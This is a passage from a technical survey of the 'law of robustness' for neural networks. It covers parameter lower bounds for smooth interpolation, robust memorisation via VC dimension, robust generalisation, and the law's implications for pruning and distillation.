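The same uncertainty affects Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs with some 200,000 numbers each. They assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and arrived at $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robust ImageNet networks then had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that these networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would put the threshold at 560 million parameters, within the range already tried. Even a low effective dimension may not settle whether the networks were large enough, because the scale of the data also matters. For isoperimetry, a sphere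 of radius $r < 1$ in $d$ dimensions behaves as if it had $d/r^2$ dimensions.

In low dimension, label noise can also force any function that fits the data to be steep, however many parameters it has. Among $n$ points in a $d$-dimensional ball, many have a neighbour within a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$. If noise gives two neighbours different labels, a function that fits both has to be steep between them. Wu and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$ on the steepness of any such function. For 50,000 images, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and 1.7 in 20, so the bound matters only when $n$ is exponentially large in $d$.

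### Data with heavier tails

Between isoperimetry and no assumption at all lies exponential concentration, which requires

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2 \exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{d}\, t}{\sqrt{c}\, L}\right)$$

for every bounded function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. Smooth functions still stay close to their means, but large deviations are much less rare. In 100 dimensions, with $c = L = 1$, the probability of a deviation of 0.5 can be as high as 1.3 percent, compared with 7 in a million under isoperimetry. An example is a distribution whose coordinates are independent and follow the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian.

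*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* proves that the lower bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{nd/p}$ survives under this weaker assumption, with the same constant, as long as $Q \le 61n$. Here $Q$ is roughly $p$ times the usual logarithm. The condition is restrictive, because it confines the result to networks with at most a few dozen parameters per example, and the $nd$ threshold lies far outside that range when $d$ is large. For larger networks, the paper proves a lower bound of

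$$\frac{\varepsilon}{64} \sqrt{\frac{d}{c}} \; \frac{n}{n+Q},$$

which falls to a constant at about $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters. The union bound explains the change. The chance that a fixed function fits the noise is now about $e^{-n\sqrt{d}/L}$ instead of $e^{-nd/L^2}$, so a class needs only $e^{n\sqrt{d}/L}$ functions for one of them to fit by luck. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the threshold drops from a million parameters to 100,000.

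This loss is more than a weakness of the proof, because the paper constructs data and a class of functions for which the lower bound really is that low. However, the construction gives each candidate function its own coordinate, so the dimension is exponential in $Q$, and $Q$ has to exceed $2^{28}n$. It remains open whether the same can happen in a moderate number of dimensions. For data with exponential tails, the proved requirement is therefore $n\sqrt{d}$, but the true one may be higher.

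### Weights of unlimited size

Bubeck and Sellke's limit on the size of the weights is harder to remove. They showed this with a three-layer network that has a single adjustable parameter. The signs of the $d$ coordinates divide the unit sphere into $2^d$ cells. If $n$ is at most $2^d/100$, most of $n$ random points are alone in their cells. For each way of assigning $+1$ or $-1$ to the cells, there is a function that takes those values everywhere except in narrow strips along the borders, with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$. The network contains all $2^{2^d}$ of these functions, and the parameter selects one. With high probability, some setting of the parameter matches at least three quarters of the points' coin-toss labels. With $p = 1$ and without its logarithmic factor, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{nd}$, which is far more than $d^{3/2}$ when $n$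 is exponentially large in $d$.

The parameter in this network has to be enormous because it stores one binary digit per cell. In 20 dimensions there are about a million cells, so the parameter can have over 300,000 decimal digits. The logarithm in the theorem accounts for this, and such a parameter would count as roughly 700,000 ordinary ones. Real networks store each weight in a few bytes, so they can't fit this much information into one parameter.

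Shmalo proved that two-layer ReLU networks can't escape the theorem by using huge weights. The output of a ReLU neuron has a kink along a hyperplane, where its slope changes abruptly. Once neurons with the same hyperplane are merged, every other neuron is linear near a typical point of that hyperplane, so the change in the network's slope there comes from one neuron alone. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't change its slope by more than $2L$, which limits that neuron's contribution. So one can rewrite a smooth network with weights of limited size, even if the original weights are huge. A finite net of functions can then cover all smooth networks of a given width, and the rest of the proof still works.

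For a ReLU network with $m$ neurons and inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in at least three dimensions, the result is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c_0\, \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1) \log\big(C_0 (m+1) nd/\varepsilon\big)}}.$$

Shmalo also proved a version in which the number of distinct kinks replaces $m$. If 1,000 neurons share ten hyperplanes, they count as ten neurons, so redundant neurons don't lower the bound. This version depends on the function the network computes, not on how many weights represent it.

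The argument fails for smooth activations because, without kinks, two almost identical neurons with huge weights of opposite sign can nearly cancel and leave a smooth function. A small Lipschitz constant then no longer limits the weights. For general activations, Shmalo proved the conjecture for a single neuron up to a logarithm, and for two or three neurons in certain ranges of dimension.

### Other losses and a law for classifiers

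Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extended the law from squared error to a larger family of losses. Each comes from a convex function $\phi$. If the label is $y$ and the prediction is $\hat y$, the loss is

$$\phi(y) - \phi(\hat y) - \phi'(\hat y)(y - \hat y),$$

the gap at $y$ between $\phi$ and its tangent line at $\hat y$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t^2$ gives squared error, and choosing negative entropy leads to the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers train on. For every loss in this family the best prediction is the average label $g(x)$. This lets Das, Batra and Srivastava split the training error into noise and signal much as Bubeck and Sellke did, including for networks with several outputs. Their proof needs the loss to be Lipschitz, and cross-entropy meets this condition only if the predicted probabilities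 stay away from zero.

A second mismatch with classification remains even after changing the loss. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so dividing all scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction and every adversarial example unchanged but makes the Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller. *The Price of Robustness* avoids this problem by measuring distances between inputs. For a classifier $f$ with two classes, let $h_f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that $f$ puts in the other class. The paper calls the mean of this distance over the data the class stability, $S(f) = \mathbb{E}[h_f(x)]$.

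The main result concerns a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers with $\log|\mathcal{F}| \ge n$, on inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Suppose that even the best classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ has an error rate $R^*$ of at least $\varepsilon$ on the whole distribution. For large enough $n$, and under mild conditions on the shape of the classes, every classifier whose training error is at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ then has, with high probability, a class stability below the larger of two numbers,

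$$A = \frac{3K}{\varepsilon} \left(\frac{c \log|\mathcal{F}|}{nd}\right)^{1/2} \quad \text{and} \quad B = \left(\frac{8c \log(6K/\varepsilon)}{d}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $K$ is an absolute constant. Any network on a computer belongs to a finite class. With $p$ weights of 16 bits each, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is about $11p$, so $A$ is of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, while $B$ is small in high dimensions. A classifier that fits noise and keeps a constant average distance from its decision boundary therefore needs on the order of $nd$ parameters.

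This bound on the mean distance to the boundary limits robust accuracy much more directly than a bound on the Lipschitz constant does. If the mean distance is $S$, at most a share $S/t$ of inputs can be at distance $t$ or more, so robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks of size $t$ is at most $S/t$. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, 10,000 parameters and all constants set to 1, the mean distance would be at most 0.1, and robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5 would be at most 20 percent.

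Part of the limit on robustness comes from the data distribution and applies to networks of any size. Suppose a classifier gives each class half of the inputs from a single isoperimetric distribution. The distance from $x$ to the nearest input in the first class has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals zero on half of the data, so by isoperimetry its mean is at most $\sqrt{2c \ln 4/d}$. The same holds for the second class, and adding the two gives $S(f) \le 3.4\sqrt{c/d}$, or 0.34 in 100 dimensions with $c = 1$. Larger distances are possible only if the classifier gives nearly all of the distribution one label, or if the data form several clusters that each belong mostly to one class. The law extends to such clusters, and this is the case in which additional parameters could make a useful classifier more robust.

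For continuous parameters, the paper proves its law only for the mean of $|g(x)|$ divided by the Lipschitz constant of $g$, where the classifier is the sign of the score $g$. This quantity is never larger than the class stability, so an upper bound on it doesn't limit the distance to the boundary.

The paper also measured both quantities in networks of increasing width. The networks were fully connected, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each, and were trained on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Training continued until each network classified at least 99 percent of its training images correctly. The distance to the boundary was estimated by attacking each image with a perturbation that grew in steps until the predicted class changed.

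On CIFAR-10, both quantities rose with width and then levelled off, roughly in step with test accuracy. Class stability also rose with size in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and in networks on MNIST whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The trend agrees with the law but is a weak test of it. The eight-layer network with 2,048 neurons per layer has about 36 million weights. That is a quarter of $nd$ if every pixel value counts as a dimension, but 36 times $nd$ if the effective dimension is 20, so the levelling-off can't be matched to the threshold. The paper attributes the levelling-off to the best possible classifier's finite distance from its boundary, and expects this distance to be finite for the best classifier such a network can represent too. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50 percent, so these networks were far from the best possible classifier overall.

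### From the Lipschitz constant to robust accuracy

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't necessarily help an attacker, because the function may be steepest far from any image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the training labels and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient. A sum of narrow bumps does this in high dimensions, because the bumps take up almost none of the space and the function is flat everywhere else. The trade-off with size therefore applies to the maximum steepness, not the average.

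Robust accuracy falls between these two measures. The attacker chooses the perturbation but not the image, so robust accuracy depends on the worst direction at a typical image. The theorem also uses the $\ell_2$ norm, while most experiments use $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for $\ell_\infty$ but did not prove it.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares the $nd$ threshold with robust accuracy on MNIST, using results from Mądry and colleagues. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 percent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. The estimate is closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but most of the gain came at a fifth of the lowest predicted size. Because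 the range for the effective dimension is tenfold and the constant in front of $nd$ is unknown, agreement to within a factor of ten is not strong evidence for the threshold.

The comparison also passes from training data to test data, which the theorem doesn't cover. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied this step. Let $\hat R$ be the mean squared error on the unperturbed training set, and let $\rho$ be the largest perturbation in the $\ell_2$ norm. An attack can move the output by at most $L\rho$, so the error on attacked training examples is at most

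$$\left(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

On new data, the expected error can't fall below the noise level $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. If $\sigma^2 = 0.13$, $L = 1$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the network fits the training data exactly, its error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.13 on new data. So a network that fits noisy labels smoothly will have a higher error under attack on new data than on the training set, however many parameters it has.

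More and colleagues derived two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. One is of order $n^{1/d}$, like the bound of Wu and colleagues. The other applies to functions with small loss under attack and depends on the perturbation size. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, and More and colleagues state that it would appear only under further assumptions such as isoperimetry. It therefore remains an open question how many parameters a network needs for low robust error on new data.

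### Enough parameters without robustness

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that one simple model stays fragile however far it exceeds the law's minimum size, and that another becomes robust at about that size. They measured robustness at a new input $z$ by the sensitivity

$$\mathcal{S}(z) = \|z\| \, \|\nabla_z f(z)\|,$$

which estimates how much the output changes, to first order, when an attacker moves $z$ by a fixed fraction of its length in the worst direction. A robust model keeps this value bounded as the dimension and the number of examples grow. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the sensitivity concerns a typical input.

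The first model, called random features, is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the $k$ output weights, so $p = k$. Bombari and colleagues showed that if the labels are noisy and the activation has a nonzero average slope, the sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$ with high probability. This holds for every $k$ sufficiently larger than $n$ and $d$, even far above $nd$, where the universal lower bound of order $\sqrt{nd/k}$ is close to zero. Adding neurons therefore doesn't stop the sensitivity from growing with $n$. The proof requires $n$ to grow more slowly than $d^{3/2}$. The bound grows slowly, since $n^{1/6}$ is about 6 for 50,000 examples and 10 for a million.

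The second model is the neural tangent kernel model, which replaces a two-layer network by its linear approximation around the initial weights. All $p = 2kd$ first-layer weights of its $2k$ neurons are adjustable. If the activation is even, meaning that it gives the same output for $t$ and $-t$, and $n$ is at most of order $k$, the sensitivity is at most of order

$$\log k \, \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

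This matches the universal lower bound except for the logarithm, so about $nd$ parameters are enough here. Gradient descent on the two-layer network itself finds a similar solution when the initial weights are suitably scaled. Bombari and colleagues therefore regard the result as proving the second conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, that networks can attain the bound, though with sensitivity in place of the Lipschitz constant. The result also assumes that $k$ is at most of order $d$. Together, the conditions limit the number of examples to at most a constant times the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training images as there are pixel values in each image.

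In experiments with 400 to 1,600 examples, the activation mattered more than the parameter count. Under the tangent kernel model on synthetic data, the sensitivity kept falling as the network grew when the activation was $x^2$, but levelled off at a value about ten times as high with $\tanh$. The difference also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in robustness because of their activations.

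These results describe only the solution that ordinary training finds. When $k$ is much larger than $n$, many settings of the output weights fit the data, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. The universal law covers every function in the class. The random-features theorem doesn't rule out that some other setting of the weights is robust, or that adversarial training would find it. Bombari and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work.

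### Stopping at the noise level

All these laws apply only to functions whose training error is below the noise level, the lowest expected error possible on new data. Stopping training at that level, as Bubeck and Sellke suggest, therefore avoids the lower bound. It may also avoid robust overfitting, the drop in robust test accuracy late in training that Rice, Wong and Kolter observed.

The laws may explain this. Late in training, the network has learned most of what carries over to new images and starts to fit individual noisy labels. If it has fewer than $nd$ parameters, it can fit them only by becoming steeper. By the law for classifiers, its decision boundary must then also lie close to typical new images. The inequality of More and colleagues is not enough for this explanation, because it implies a gap between training and test error but not a rise in test error.

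Robust overfitting would also occur if the training set were too small to determine a robust classifier, and stopping early would help in that case too. If the cause is instead a shortage of parameters, a network far above the threshold should at least be able to fit the noise without becoming steep, whereas adding parameters needn't help if the problem is too little data.

Stopping training early doesn't guarantee a smooth function either. A network can reach a training error of exactly $\sigma^2$ by fitting some of the noise and missing some of the signal. The theorem then sets no lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but the constant can still be large.

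Whether the law applies to a given robust network depends on the noise level, which nobody knows for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate it with the test error of good networks with ordinary training. The ordinarily trained network listed in RobustBench misclassifies about 5 percent of CIFAR-10 test images. If that is the noise level, the theorem does not cover an adversarially trained network that misclassifies more than 5 percent of its unperturbed training images. Too few parameters could still make such a network fragile if the noise-free function is itself too complicated for it to represent robustly, but showing this requires a different kind of proof.

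## Proofs that count the parameters needed to classify every point robustly

A second family of proofs concerns how large a network must be to give the right label everywhere in a ball around each training point. These proofs use neither label noise nor a Lipschitz constant, so the labels may follow any pattern or none, and the function may be arbitrarily steep between the balls.

An architecture memorises $n$ points if, for any $n$ distinct points and any labelling of them, some setting of its weights gives every point the right label. Robust memorisation also requires the right label throughout a ball of radius $\mu$ around each training point. This is possible only if balls with different labels don't overlap. Let $2r$ be the separation, the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. The balls stay apart as long as $\mu < r$, so the difficulty depends on the ratio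 $\lambda = \mu/r$, which lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling the data doesn't change $\lambda$, and a network can absorb the rescaling in its first layer.

For photographs, $\lambda$ is probably well below 1. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that classes in real datasets are well separated and that attack budgets are often much smaller than the distance between them.

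### The VC-dimension lower bound

The proofs measure capacity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can shatter, meaning label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, because for each of the eight possible labellings there is a line that produces it. No set of four points allows all sixteen labellings, so the VC dimension of lines is 3.

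Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that any function class able to memorise $n$ points in $d$ dimensions robustly has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. Ordinary memorisation needs far less, since a four-layer network with order $n$ parameters can do it with a VC dimension of at most order $n \log n$. The theorem allows the perturbation balls around the points to come arbitrarily close to touching. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the bound changes when the balls must stay further apart.

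A case in three dimensions shows where the factor $d$ comes from. Suppose a class can robustly memorise any two points with $\lambda = 0.82$. It can then shatter the three points $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. To give them the labels $+$, $-$ and $+$, take a training set with $a = (1,-1,1)$ labelled $+$ and $b = (-1,1,-1)$ labelled $-$. These are $2\sqrt3 \approx 3.46$ apart, so $r \approx 1.73$ and the balls around them have radius $\mu \approx 1.42$. The points $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are both $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ from $a$, just inside its ball, and $(0,1,0)$ is equally far from $b$. A network that classifies both balls correctly therefore gives all three points the intended labels. Changing the signs in $a$ and $b$ gives the other seven labellings.

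With $k$ coordinates instead of three, two training points control $k$ others if $\lambda \ge \sqrt{1 - 1/k}$. Placing $n/2$ such pairs far apart gives about $kn/2$ shattered points. The largest possible $k$ is the smaller of $d$ and $\lfloor 1/(1-\lambda^2) \rfloor$.

For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, this argument yields 500,000 shattered points, half of $nd$, but only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.995. It yields 25,000 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 5,000 at $\lambda = 0.5$, fewer than the 10,000 that ordinary memorisation already requires. So the $nd$ bound on VC dimension holds when the balls almost touch, and this proof may add little or nothing for perturbation budgets like those used on photographs.

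### From VC dimension to parameters

A network with $p$ parameters in $D$ layers has a VC dimension of at most order $pD \log p$, according to a result that Gao and colleagues cite. Shattering on the order of $nd$ points therefore takes at least about

$$p \gtrsim \frac{nd}{D \log p}$$

parameters. For a fixed number of layers, this is $nd$ up to a logarithm.

The lower bound is weaker for deeper networks because the same number of parameters can produce many more labellings when arranged in more layers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound in the example is about a million parameters for a network with few layers, 100,000 for ten layers and 10,000 for 100 layers. Each layer contains at least one parameter, so $D$ is at most $p$, and the bound that holds at every depth is only of order $\sqrt{nd}$, or 1,000 parameters in the example.

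For ordinary memorisation, deep networks can make this saving. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs networks that memorise $n$ points with about $\sqrt n$ parameters, or about $n/D$ if the depth is limited to $D$. It also proves that using fewer than order $n$ parameters requires very high-precision weights. For example, 100 weights can store 10,000 arbitrary binary labels only if each holds about 100 bits. The points also must not lie too close together. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) cites a proof that order $n$ parameters are necessary when the separation is exponentially small in $n$.

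Depth weakens the lower bound on the number of weights, but the limited precision of weights on a computer restores most of it. A fixed architecture with $p$ weights of 16 bits can represent at most $2^{16p}$ functions. Shattering $v$ points takes $2^v$ functions, so the network can shatter at most $16p$ points, whatever its depth. The 500,000 points in the example then require at least 31,250 weights instead of 1,000.

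### Width and the size of the balls

Kim and colleagues also proved a lower bound that doesn't use VC dimension. For some datasets, the first hidden layer must have at least

$$\lambda^2 \min(n-1,\, d)$$

neurons, however many layers follow. One such dataset has $d+1$ points, with one label at the origin and the other at each of the $d$ unit vectors $(1,0,\ldots,0)$, $(0,1,0,\ldots,0)$ and so on. Here $r = 1/2$, so the balls have radius $\lambda/2$.

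A first layer with $m < d$ neurons computes only $m$ weighted sums of the input, so the input can move in at least $d-m$ independent directions without changing these sums or the network's output. If such a move leads from the ball around the origin to the ball around a unit vector, the network gives both ends the same label, which is wrong for one of them. To prevent this, every unit vector must be at least $\lambda$ away from the subspace of these moves. But the mean squared distance of the unit vectors from a subspace of dimension $d-m$ is $m/d$, so at least one of them is no further away than $\sqrt{m/d}$. Hence $\lambda \le \sqrt{m/d}$, and $m \ge \lambda^2 d$.

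The bound has no hidden constant. In 100 dimensions with $\lambda = 0.5$, the first layer needs 25 neurons and, if it is fully connected, 2,525 weights and offsets. A convolutional layer can have far more neurons than weights. With 64 filters at each of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, it has 65,536 neurons but only 1,728 weights, so a minimum number of neurons does not imply a comparable minimum number of weights.

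To show how many parameters are enough, Kim and colleagues project the data onto about $\lambda^2 d$ dimensions. A suitable projection multiplies the distances between points by about $\lambda$ but doesn't enlarge the balls, so balls with different labels stay apart. The rest of the network takes about $\lambda^2 d$ inputs instead of $d$. For $\lambda$ above $1/(5\sqrt d)$, the whole network has order $n d^2 \lambda^4$ parameters, of which only order $n d \lambda^2$ are nonzero, up to logarithmic factors.

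The table gives these counts for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Constants and logarithms are set to 1, except in the second column, which is exact.

| Ratio $\lambda$ | First-layer neurons needed | Nonzero parameters needed | Nonzero parameters that suffice | Parameters that suffice, counting zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 101 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 115 | 250,000 | 6,250,000 |
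| 0.9 | 81 | 229 | 810,000 | 65,610,000 |

The third and fourth columns are very far apart, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between them. The third comes from the VC dimension at unlimited depth. The width bound can't narrow the gap, because a layer can have many neurons but very few nonzero weights. For example, a first layer that copies its 100 inputs has 100 neurons and only 100 nonzero weights. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the construction is 96 percent sparse by these figures, so high sparsity by itself doesn't prevent robust memorisation. Robust memorisation does become impossible, at least on the dataset of unit vectors, when pruning leaves fewer than 25 first-layer neurons.

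For very small balls, with $\lambda$ at most $1/(5n\sqrt d)$ (2 in a million in the example), Kim and colleagues need only about $\sqrt n$ parameters, as in ordinary memorisation. They project the data onto about $\log n$ dimensions, divide that space into a grid so that each ball falls inside one cell, and memorise a label for each occupied cell. As $\lambda$ increases from this value to $1/(5\sqrt d)$, the count rises gradually from about $\sqrt n$ to about $n$, but in this range the construction misclassifies an arbitrarily small part of each ball.

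*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) studies how narrow the whole network can be. If the width $k$ is fixed and smaller than $d$, the largest $\lambda$ that works for all datasets shrinks like $n^{-2/k}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. To keep $\lambda$ from shrinking, the width has to grow like $\log n$, and this is enough if $\lambda$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. The memorising networks of Vardi and colleagues have a constant width, 12, so they can't stay robust as $n$ grows.

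But this limit applies only to extremely large datasets. With the constant in the proof, it rules out no ratio for a network of width 12 until $n$ exceeds about $10^{22}$. Egosi and colleagues showed that width $d+6$ is enough for every $\lambda$ below 1.

The requirements are stricter for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network needs a width of at least $d$ to cover all radii up to the point where the balls touch. Kim and colleagues strengthened this to $\min(n-1, d)$ neurons in the first layer for every ratio above 1/2.

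These parameter counts don't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Yu and colleagues proved that computing a robustly memorising network is NP-hard for certain simple architectures, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training brings the loss on attacked training examples close to zero if the network is wide enough, but the width their proof requires can be exponential in $d$.

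### Agreement and disagreement with the nd threshold

When the balls nearly touch and the depth is fixed, the VC argument gives a lower bound of about $nd$ parameters, as does the law of robustness. The number that suffices also follows the law's formula. Under the law, fitting coin-toss labels exactly with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes about $nd/L^2$ parameters, and the fit is robust within a ball of radius $1/L$ around each point. For points at typical distances on the unit sphere, $1/L$ is proportional to the guaranteed ratio $\lambda$, so $nd/L^2$ matches the sufficient number, $nd\lambda^2$, up to a constant factor. Both constructions save parameters by projecting the data until the points are as close together as the required robustness allows.

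The lower bounds differ more. The law requires about $nd/L^2$ parameters, while robust memorisation with $\lambda = 0.5$ might be possible with far fewer than $nd/4$. One reason is that a small Lipschitz constant restricts the function everywhere, while robust memorisation restricts it only inside the balls. Another is that the law assumes weights of bounded size, while the VC bounds allow weights of unlimited precision.

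The law holds for almost every sample from its distributions, while the bounds on robust memorisation show only that there is some dataset a small network can't robustly memorise. These bounds don't rule out a much smaller network robustly memorising CIFAR-10, whose labels are far from arbitrary.

### Robust accuracy on new images

Robustness around the training points doesn't guarantee robustness on new images. Gao and colleagues note that extra capacity seems to lower the robust training loss much more than it improves robustness on new data. Li and colleagues proved that order $nd$ parameters, up to logarithms, are enough to classify a training set robustly when $\lambda$ is below 1/2. They also proved that robust accuracy on the whole distribution can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$, even if a single hyperplane separates the classes.

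A 21-dimensional example illustrates their construction. The first 20 coordinates of each input lie on a grid with ten values per coordinate, which makes $10^{20}$ grid points, each with an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 0.5 if the label is $+$ and slightly below if it is $-$. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but a tiny perturbation can set that coordinate to exactly 0.5 and erase the information about the label. A robust classifier exists, because different grid points are at least 0.1 apart. However, it has to store the label of nearly every grid point, because the labels follow no pattern.

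Li and colleagues show that robust accuracy of 90 percent for every labelling of such a grid requires a VC dimension of at least a twentieth of the number of grid points, which here is $5 \times 10^{18}$. The last step of their proof greatly weakens the resulting bound on parameters. It combines all networks with $M$ parameters into one of order $M^3$ parameters, whose VC dimension can be as large as $M^6$, so the guaranteed minimum is only about the sixth root of the $10^{20}$ grid points, or roughly 2,000 parameters. With 16-bit weights, counting the possible networks gives a minimum of more than $10^{16}$ parameters. In 3,072 dimensions, even the sixth root of the number of grid points is about $10^{512}$.

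Robust classification takes fewer parameters when the data have a low effective dimension $k$. Li and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a suitably regular $k$-dimensional surface, a number of parameters exponential in $k$, up to a factor of $\log d$ in the exponent, is enough. They also proved that an exponential number is sometimes necessary. But their proof of sufficiency covers only perturbations that keep the input on the surface, and an attacker who changes pixels freely can move it off.

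Li and colleagues conjecture that networks have low robust accuracy on test images because of this limit on what they can represent. Their proof doesn't establish this for photographs, because it depends on labels with no pattern. Existing networks classify most CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, so most of that task doesn't require an impossibly large network.

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) uses the same gap to explain robust overfitting. If a network of moderate size can classify unperturbed images accurately, then about $nd$ extra parameters are enough to make it robust around the training images. Robustness on new images can still take exponentially many parameters. Adversarial training may therefore produce a network that is accurate on new images but robust only around its training images. In this account, a network that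 reaches a low robust training loss can still have too few parameters for robust test accuracy.

The grid construction resembles Nakkiran's second task, in which an attacker erases a weak signal and the classifier must then compute a hard function. If the function is hard enough, every classifier that runs in less than exponential time has a robust accuracy barely above 50 percent. Nakkiran suggests that a more realistic version would use a function that is hard only for neural networks of a given size.

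Nakkiran's first task, in which each coordinate matches the label 51 percent of the time, also produces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy among simple classifiers. A classifier that reads one coordinate is right 51 percent of the time with or without an attack, because a shift of 1/2 can't change the coordinate's sign. One that adds up three coordinates has a clean accuracy of 51.5 percent, but it withstands the attack only if all three are right, which happens 13.3 percent of the time. With 101 coordinates, clean accuracy is about 58 percent and robust accuracy is nearly zero. Nakkiran proved that this trade-off holds for all classifiers that add up a subset of the coordinates with equal weights.

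Random noise of the same size has little effect on the sum of many coordinates, because the shifts mostly cancel. Rounding the coordinates removes the trade-off, so Nakkiran suggests that the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training may come from the limits of current classifiers, not from the task itself. If the main limit for photographs is capacity, this loss should shrink as networks grow.

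## What the theorem says about a pruned network

Pruning sets most weights to zero, so the natural guess is that the law of robustness applies with the surviving weights in place of all the weights. This is nearly right, but someone also had to choose which weights survive, and a choice made with the training data in view is itself a way of fitting the data. The second half of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem accounts for this. Suppose a network has $p$ weights, of which at most $s$ are nonzero, and keep the other assumptions of the dense theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such network with a training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ satisfies

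$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{C_2 c}} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{s \log\big(p\,(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon)\big) + \log(4/\delta)}}.$$

The dense version has $p \log(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon)$ in the denominator, which the sparse version replaces with $s \log(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon) + s \log p$, so the denominator now depends only logarithmically on the size of the original network.

### Where the extra logarithm comes from

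The proof of the dense theorem replaces a continuous class of networks with a finite net and takes the logarithm of the net's size. For a fixed mask, a pruned network has $s$ adjustable weights, and a net of at most $(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon)^s$ members covers all their settings. There are at most $p^s$ masks, because each of the $s$ surviving positions has at most $p$ options. Together, the nets for all masks contain at most $\big(p\,(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon)\big)^s$ functions, and the logarithm of this number is the term in the theorem.

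Ten weights with ten possible settings each give $10^{10}$ possible networks. If only two of the weights may be nonzero, there are 45 masks with at most 100 settings each, so at most 4,500 networks remain. Choosing the mask multiplies the number of networks by 45, which is far less than the factor of $10^8$ lost by setting the other eight weights to zero.

The combined net includes every mask, so the bound holds regardless of how the mask was found. For example, one can train the dense network before pruning it, prune in rounds and retrain between them, or test every possible mask on the training set and keep the best.

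The same reasoning applies to distillation, which trains a large network and then trains a small one to reproduce its outputs. The large network may have enough parameters for a smooth fit, but the small one cannot copy it accurately enough to fit the noisy labels and also be as smooth. Such a copy would be a smooth fit with few parameters, which the theorem rules out for the small network's class, however the network is trained.

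If the small network's architecture is fixed in advance, the dense theorem applies to it with its own parameter count. If it is a pruned part of the large network, the large network's size enters through $\log p$. In the invented example of 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, $nd$ is a million, and 10,000 surviving weights give a floor of 10. Lowering that floor to 1 through $\log p$ alone would require $\log p$ to be about 100, which means an original network of about $10^{43}$ weights. Bubeck and Sellke therefore conclude that distillation can't avoid the law unless the original network is exponentially large. Distillation can still help in other ways, since the theorem doesn't cover a small network that copies the large one's answers without fitting the label noise.

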